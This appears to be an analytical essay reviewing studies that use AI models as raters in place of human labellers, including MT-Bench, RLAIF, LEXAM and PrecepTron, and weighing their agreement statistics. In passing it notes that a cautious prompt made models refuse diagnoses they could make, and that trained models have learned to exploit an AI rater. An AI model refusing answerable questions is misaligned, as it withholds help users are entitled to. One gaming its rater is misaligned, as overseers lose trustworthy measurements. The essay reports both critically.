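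Afrasyab also reports that one physician's ratings of the second sample were unusable. The physician had called 5.8% of answers unsafe in the earlier sample but called 87.8% unsafe in this one, and gave nearly identical reasons for most of them. The study also dropped 21 of the 90 answers in the second sample because they were cut off or impossible to judge. Both AI raters had called a disproportionate share of those 21 answers unsafe.

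An AI rater might also have favored answers to the cautious prompt only because they had section headings. To test this, Afrasyab wrote two more prompts with the same headings. GPT-5.4-nano rated 22.9% of answers unsafe under the cautious prompt, 37.7% under a neutral prompt and 79.8% under a prompt to commit to a diagnosis. The rate was 46.7% under the ordinary prompt, which had no headings. The headings alone can't explain the ratings, since the three prompts that shared them had very different rates.

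Afrasyab concludes that the AI ratings are reliable for the direction of an effect and for ranking, but not for absolute rates. The claim about ranking is doubtful. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 54 points higher than Sonnet's, but its rate for Grok 4.3 was only about 5 points higher, so the choice of rater could change how far apart two models appear, or even which appears safer. Direction wasn't always reliable either. In a smaller experiment with contradictory evidence, the cautious prompt seemed to make Gemini worse in GPT-5.4-nano's ratings and better in Sonnet's.

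The study also shows why the rated quality has to match the intended use. The safety rating counts a refusal to diagnose as safe even when the case contains all the necessary information. On such cases, the cautious prompt cut the rate of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%, and Gemini's rate from 75% to 17%. A third AI rater produced those figures, and no clinician has checked them.

### MT-Bench and the 85% figure

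*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) makes the best-known claim that AI labels match human labels. People and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers from six chatbots to the questions in MT-Bench. Excluding tie votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

At first sight it is odd that people should agree more with GPT-4 than with each other. But this is what would happen if GPT-4 usually picked the most popular answer. Suppose each person independently sides with the majority on a share q of the pairs. Two people then agree on

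q² + (1 − q)²

of the pairs, which is 81% when q is about 0.89. A rater that always chose the majority's answer would agree with individual people 89% of the time. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's 85% means that it matched the majority on about 94% of the pairs, compared with 89% for one person. The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to dissent on every pair, and that the 85% and 81% come from similar pairs. Within those limits, Zheng and colleagues had good grounds for saying that GPT-4's judgments were close to the majority's.

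Leaving out ties makes the task easier, though, because it removes many of the pairs that are hard to judge. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. Both name a winner on 60 of them and agree on 51, which is 85%. On the other 40, at least one rater calls a tie, and they agree on 14, so their agreement on all 100 pairs is 65%. The two figures also have different baselines, since random choices agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three.

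When ties are excluded, a rater can raise its agreement score by calling a tie whenever it is unsure. Using votes from the Chatbot Arena website, Zheng and colleagues found that several AI raters agreed with people about equally often when ties were excluded, but GPT-4 had named a winner far more often. GPT-4 was therefore much more useful than one would conclude from the agreement figures alone.

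The 85% also depends on which models the raters compared. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to almost 100% for models far apart in quality. A developer comparing two versions of one model will usually see agreement closer to 70%. If agreement is 70% and errors are equally common in both directions, J is 0.4, and a true win rate of 55% to 45% would appear as 52% to 48%. People presumably agree with each other less on such pairs too, so a fair audit would need to measure human agreement on the same matchups.

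When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. The answers can show whether GPT-4's reasoning is persuasive, but determining who was right would require an independent arbiter who hadn't read that reasoning.

Later researchers have found both higher agreement and new reasons for caution. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations with language models, lists several examples. The JudgeLM paper reported that its open AI raters agreed over 90% of the time with the AI model that had taught them, rather than with people, and that they favored some answers because of their position and format. Another project, ADVERSA, found that an AI rater's reliability could vary between rounds of an attack and with the model under attack. AI raters also failed AltRA-Test, the replacement test that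 Omar and colleagues developed, more often than they passed it. MT-Bench established that AI raters could predict people's clear preferences among the chatbots of 2023, but not that they could do so for other tasks or for models of nearly equal quality.

### AI feedback against human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) was the first direct test of whether models trained on AI labels perform as well as models trained on human labels. It compared both with the same baseline model, which had learned only from example answers. Human evaluators preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, and the human-trained model's summaries 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%.

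Using human evaluators, who had no connection to the AI labels, strengthens this design. A model trained on AI labels may learn to please AI raters in particular, so an AI rater could have favored it unfairly.

The weak point is the size of the remaining uncertainty. The differences of 2 points and 1 point weren't statistically significant, but, as with any replacement test, the important question is how large a loss the data could rule out. Suppose people compare the two trained models directly 400 times and split evenly, 200 to 200. The 95% margin is

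1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 points either way. The true win rate of the model trained on AI feedback could then be anywhere from 45% to 55%. Cutting the margin to 2.5 points would take more than 1,500 comparisons.

Comparing each model with a baseline leaves even more uncertainty. If each of the four percentages came from 400 separate comparisons, the difference would range from 8 points worse with AI feedback to 4 points better for summaries, and from about 8 points worse to 6 points better for helpfulness. Human feedback had raised the helpfulness win rate only 14 points above 50%, which would mean no improvement, so a loss of 8 points would be more than half of its benefit.

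Evaluators rated the harmlessness of each response separately instead of choosing between two, and AI feedback did better than human feedback. This claim of better performance doesn't depend on a failure to find a difference. However, a model can become less harmful by refusing more requests, as Gemini did with the cautious medical prompt, so studies need to measure helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

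The caveats tend to disappear as others repeat the result. In the introduction to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write that AI feedback cuts labeling costs "while maintaining comparable performance". They don't mention there which tasks this covers or how large a loss in performance is still possible.

Similar outcomes also don't prove that the two sets of labels were equally good. Liu and colleagues say the penalty for moving too far from the original model steadies training when the reward model is noisy or wrong. That penalty could also hide moderate differences between AI and human labels, which harder or longer training might reveal. Later experiments gave mixed results. Miranda and colleagues got better reward models from mixtures of human and AI labels than from either kind alone, while other researchers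 have seen models collapse after learning to exploit an AI rater.

### A rater within the human range

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) claims that AI labels equal human labels. Its benchmark tests how well 14 models find formulas that explain scientific data. GPT-5.4-mini rates whether a formula respects scientific constraints (validity) and how much of a hidden equation it recovers (structure). GPT-4.1 checks whether a formula written from memory matches a published one (memorization).

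Five researchers with scientific training checked 135 items for each score, without seeing the AI's verdict or the name of the model that produced the formula. The table shows Cohen's kappa, using the weighted form for structure.

| | AI rater and expert majority | Two experts, average | Two experts, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |
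| Memorization | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.62–0.88 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the AI raters agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, because each value in the first column lies within the human range. This standard is lenient because five experts form ten pairs, and the pair that agrees least sets the lower limit. One careless expert would lower the limit and make the AI more likely to pass, and adding experts can only widen the range.

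The comparison is also uneven, because the AI is compared with the majority of five experts, while each expert is compared with one other. If the experts disagree because of independent slips, a typical expert's kappa with the correct label is roughly the square root of the kappa between two experts. For validity, that makes the AI's benchmark √0.87, or 0.93. If they disagree because some items are ambiguous and every expert is guessing on them, the majority is no easier to match and the benchmark stays at 0.87. The AI's 0.82 is below both, although its interval just reaches 0.87. On the other two scores, the same reasoning gives benchmarks of 0.84 to 0.92 and 0.76 to 0.87, so the AI may or may not be as good as a typical expert.

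For most uses of the benchmark, rater errors that favor one model would matter more than the average kappa. The validity check covered 892 criteria, and the AI disagreed with the experts on 8% of them. That is only about 99 criteria for each of the nine models in the sample, so each model's error rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. GPT-6 led GPT-5.5 by only 1.1 points in validity, and the paper doesn't treat that lead as established. Its 14.2-point lead in structure would be much harder to explain by rater error. The sample left out five of the 14 models, and GPT-5.4-mini was both a rater and one of the models it rated.

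### A rater that beat three legal experts

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used a formal replacement test. The benchmark consists of questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three AI models grade each answer to an open question against a professor's solution, and the lowest grade counts.

Three legal experts independently graded 50 randomly chosen answers from 0 to 10 without seeing the AI's grades. The researchers ran the test by Calderon and colleagues, which sets aside one expert at a time and checks whether the AI's grades or that expert's are closer to those of the other two. The AI was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, significantly more often than each expert. It passed with no allowance for its lower cost, although the recommended allowance for replacing experts is 0.2.

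Fan and colleagues also tested a rater that gives every answer the same grade. The best constant grades were closer than the experts' grades about half the time, but none was significantly better than any expert's. The test therefore doesn't pass a rater that can't tell answers apart.

The result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried 12 single models and combinations on the same 50 answers and chose the cheapest one that beat all three experts. Five of the 12 did so, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, but a fair estimate would need answers not used in the selection. The paper also describes a pair of cheaper open models as surpassing the human experts, but that pair beat all three only with an allowance of 0.15 and beat none without an allowance.

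Taking the lowest grade helps partly because some AI graders are too generous. GPT-4o's grades were 1.19 points above the experts' average, while Claude Sonnet 4's were 0.39 below it. But taking the lowest of three grades also penalizes answers the graders disagree on, and some models may write more such answers than others.

The choice of rater changes which model comes first. GPT-4o alone gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 82.2 out of 100 and GPT-5 an average of 78.1. The chosen combination put GPT-5 ahead, by 70.2 to 67.4. Both raters had passed the replacement test on the same 50 answers. The test shows that a rater grades individual answers about as well as an expert, but two raters that pass can still rank models differently.

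The experts were also coauthors of the paper, and the AI's prompt came from their colleagues, so other lawyers might agree with it less. Only 13 of the 50 answers were in English. The researchers found no significant difference between the AI's performance in English and German, but a sample this small could easily miss one. Because the researchers designed the prompt for AI-written answers, the AI's grades matched the experts' opinions less well when people had written the answers, so passing this test doesn't justify letting the AI grade students.

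### Raters trained to match physicians

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, started with AI raters that did not agree well with people. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in seven studies. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on a small share of these scores, from 2 to 46 cases per task, and named the result PrecepTron.

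For two of the tasks, agreement means a score within 1 point of the physicians' on a scale from 0 to 5. For the others, it means a score within 10% of the full scale. The table gives the percentage agreement, with weighted kappa in brackets.

| | PrecepTron | Two physicians | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) | 74–87% |
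| Diagnostic reasoning | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) | 28–68% |
| Treatment decisions | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) | 71–84% |
| Consultation notes | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) | 75–82% |
| Emergency diagnoses | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) | 86–91% |

Buckley and colleagues report that PrecepTron matched or exceeded physicians on three of the five tasks. This is true by percentage, but by kappa PrecepTron did so only on the difficult published cases. The percentage is a lenient measure. On the 0-to-5 scale, for example, a rater that always gave a 4 would count as correct whenever physicians gave a 3, 4 or 5. For emergency diagnoses, the extra training raised the percentage from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. The AI also had an easier target, as in the scientific-law benchmark, because the researchers compared it with a reconciled or average score where one was available but compared physicians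 with each other.

Some of the tests use very few cases. The diagnostic reasoning task has 185 test responses about only four patients. The confidence intervals treat the responses as independent, so they don't show how much the result might change with four other patients.

The paper's protocol for testing an AI rater includes the warning that "validation on someone else's task does not transfer", and the results support it. Claude agreed with physicians more often than GPT-5 or Gemini did on three tasks, but on diagnostic reasoning it agreed only 28% of the time, compared with Gemini's 68%. It also scored the difficult published cases 17 percentage points lower than physicians did, but the emergency diagnoses 4 points higher. A team that validated Claude only on emergency diagnoses would have missed both the low agreement on diagnostic reasoning and the harsh scoring of the published cases.

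Buckley and colleagues also replaced the physicians' scores with PrecepTron's in five published studies, and the main findings stayed the same, including comparisons of AI models with doctors. This is good evidence for using PrecepTron to repeat those studies with new models. It doesn't independently confirm the studies' findings, because PrecepTron learned from the same physicians and, as the paper acknowledges, inherited their biases. In a later experiment, PrecepTron gave full marks to a list of possible diagnoses that named only thyroid and heart-rhythm disorders, although the patient had a fistula between the esophagus and the sac around the heart. Buckley and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the physicians' leniency.

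### The verdicts

| Source | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with each other | Supported for clear preferences between chatbot answers in 2023, but weaker for closely matched models |
| Lee and colleagues | AI feedback trains models as well as human feedback | Plausible for summaries and helpfulness, but a moderate loss remains possible |
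| Huang and colleagues | AI raters agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other | Probably not for validity and undecided for the other scores, but adequate for large gaps between models |
| Fan and colleagues | An AI rater can replace a legal expert | Supported for grading single AI-written answers, but not for close rankings or students' work |
| Buckley and colleagues | A trained rater reaches physician-level agreement on three of five tasks | Supported by percentages on three tasks and by kappa on one |
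| Afrasyab | The AI rater is a sensitive screen that raises many false alarms | False alarms well supported, but sensitivity rests on very few unsafe answers |

### What the checks cost

Defenders of AI raters can object that few teams could meet these standards. The legal experts each needed about ten hours to grade 50 answers, or 12 minutes per answer. At that speed, one expert would need 160 hours to label the roughly 800 answers required to test a margin of 5 points. Grading every open answer in the benchmark, from 35 models on 2,541 questions, would take nearly 18,000 hours. GPT-4o's share of the grading cost about $100. Without an AI rater, the benchmark would have to be far smaller.

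They can also point out that human panels rarely face such checks. One of the three physicians in Afrasyab's study returned an unusable set of ratings, and Buckley and colleagues warn that another panel may not reproduce the results of a small group of physicians. The alternative to an AI rater is the people a team can actually hire, who may be hasty or inconsistent.

These are good arguments for matching the amount of checking to the stakes. An engineer who uses an AI rater to pick the best of ten draft prompts, and then has people review the winner, loses little if the rater picks the second best. Collecting about 50 human labels and looking at the errors in each direction may be enough. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 scored responses that range from poor to excellent. They recommend that at least two physicians score each response, so the team can also see how much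 the physicians agree.

But a small check supports only a modest claim. If a rater agrees with people on 43 of 50 answers, the 95% interval for its agreement runs from 74% to 93%. The engineer can reasonably say the rater is useful for sorting drafts. Even when the stakes are low, the engineer would need to set a margin for how much worse than a person the rater may be, and have enough labels to test it, before saying the rater is as good as a person.

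Teams can reduce the cost by sharing human labels. Fan and colleagues offer their experts' grades for testing other raters on the same benchmark, and Buckley and colleagues have released 7,395 of the physicians' scores. Shared labels become less useful as a test each time a team uses them to choose a rater or improve a prompt, so a team should set some aside for a single final test.
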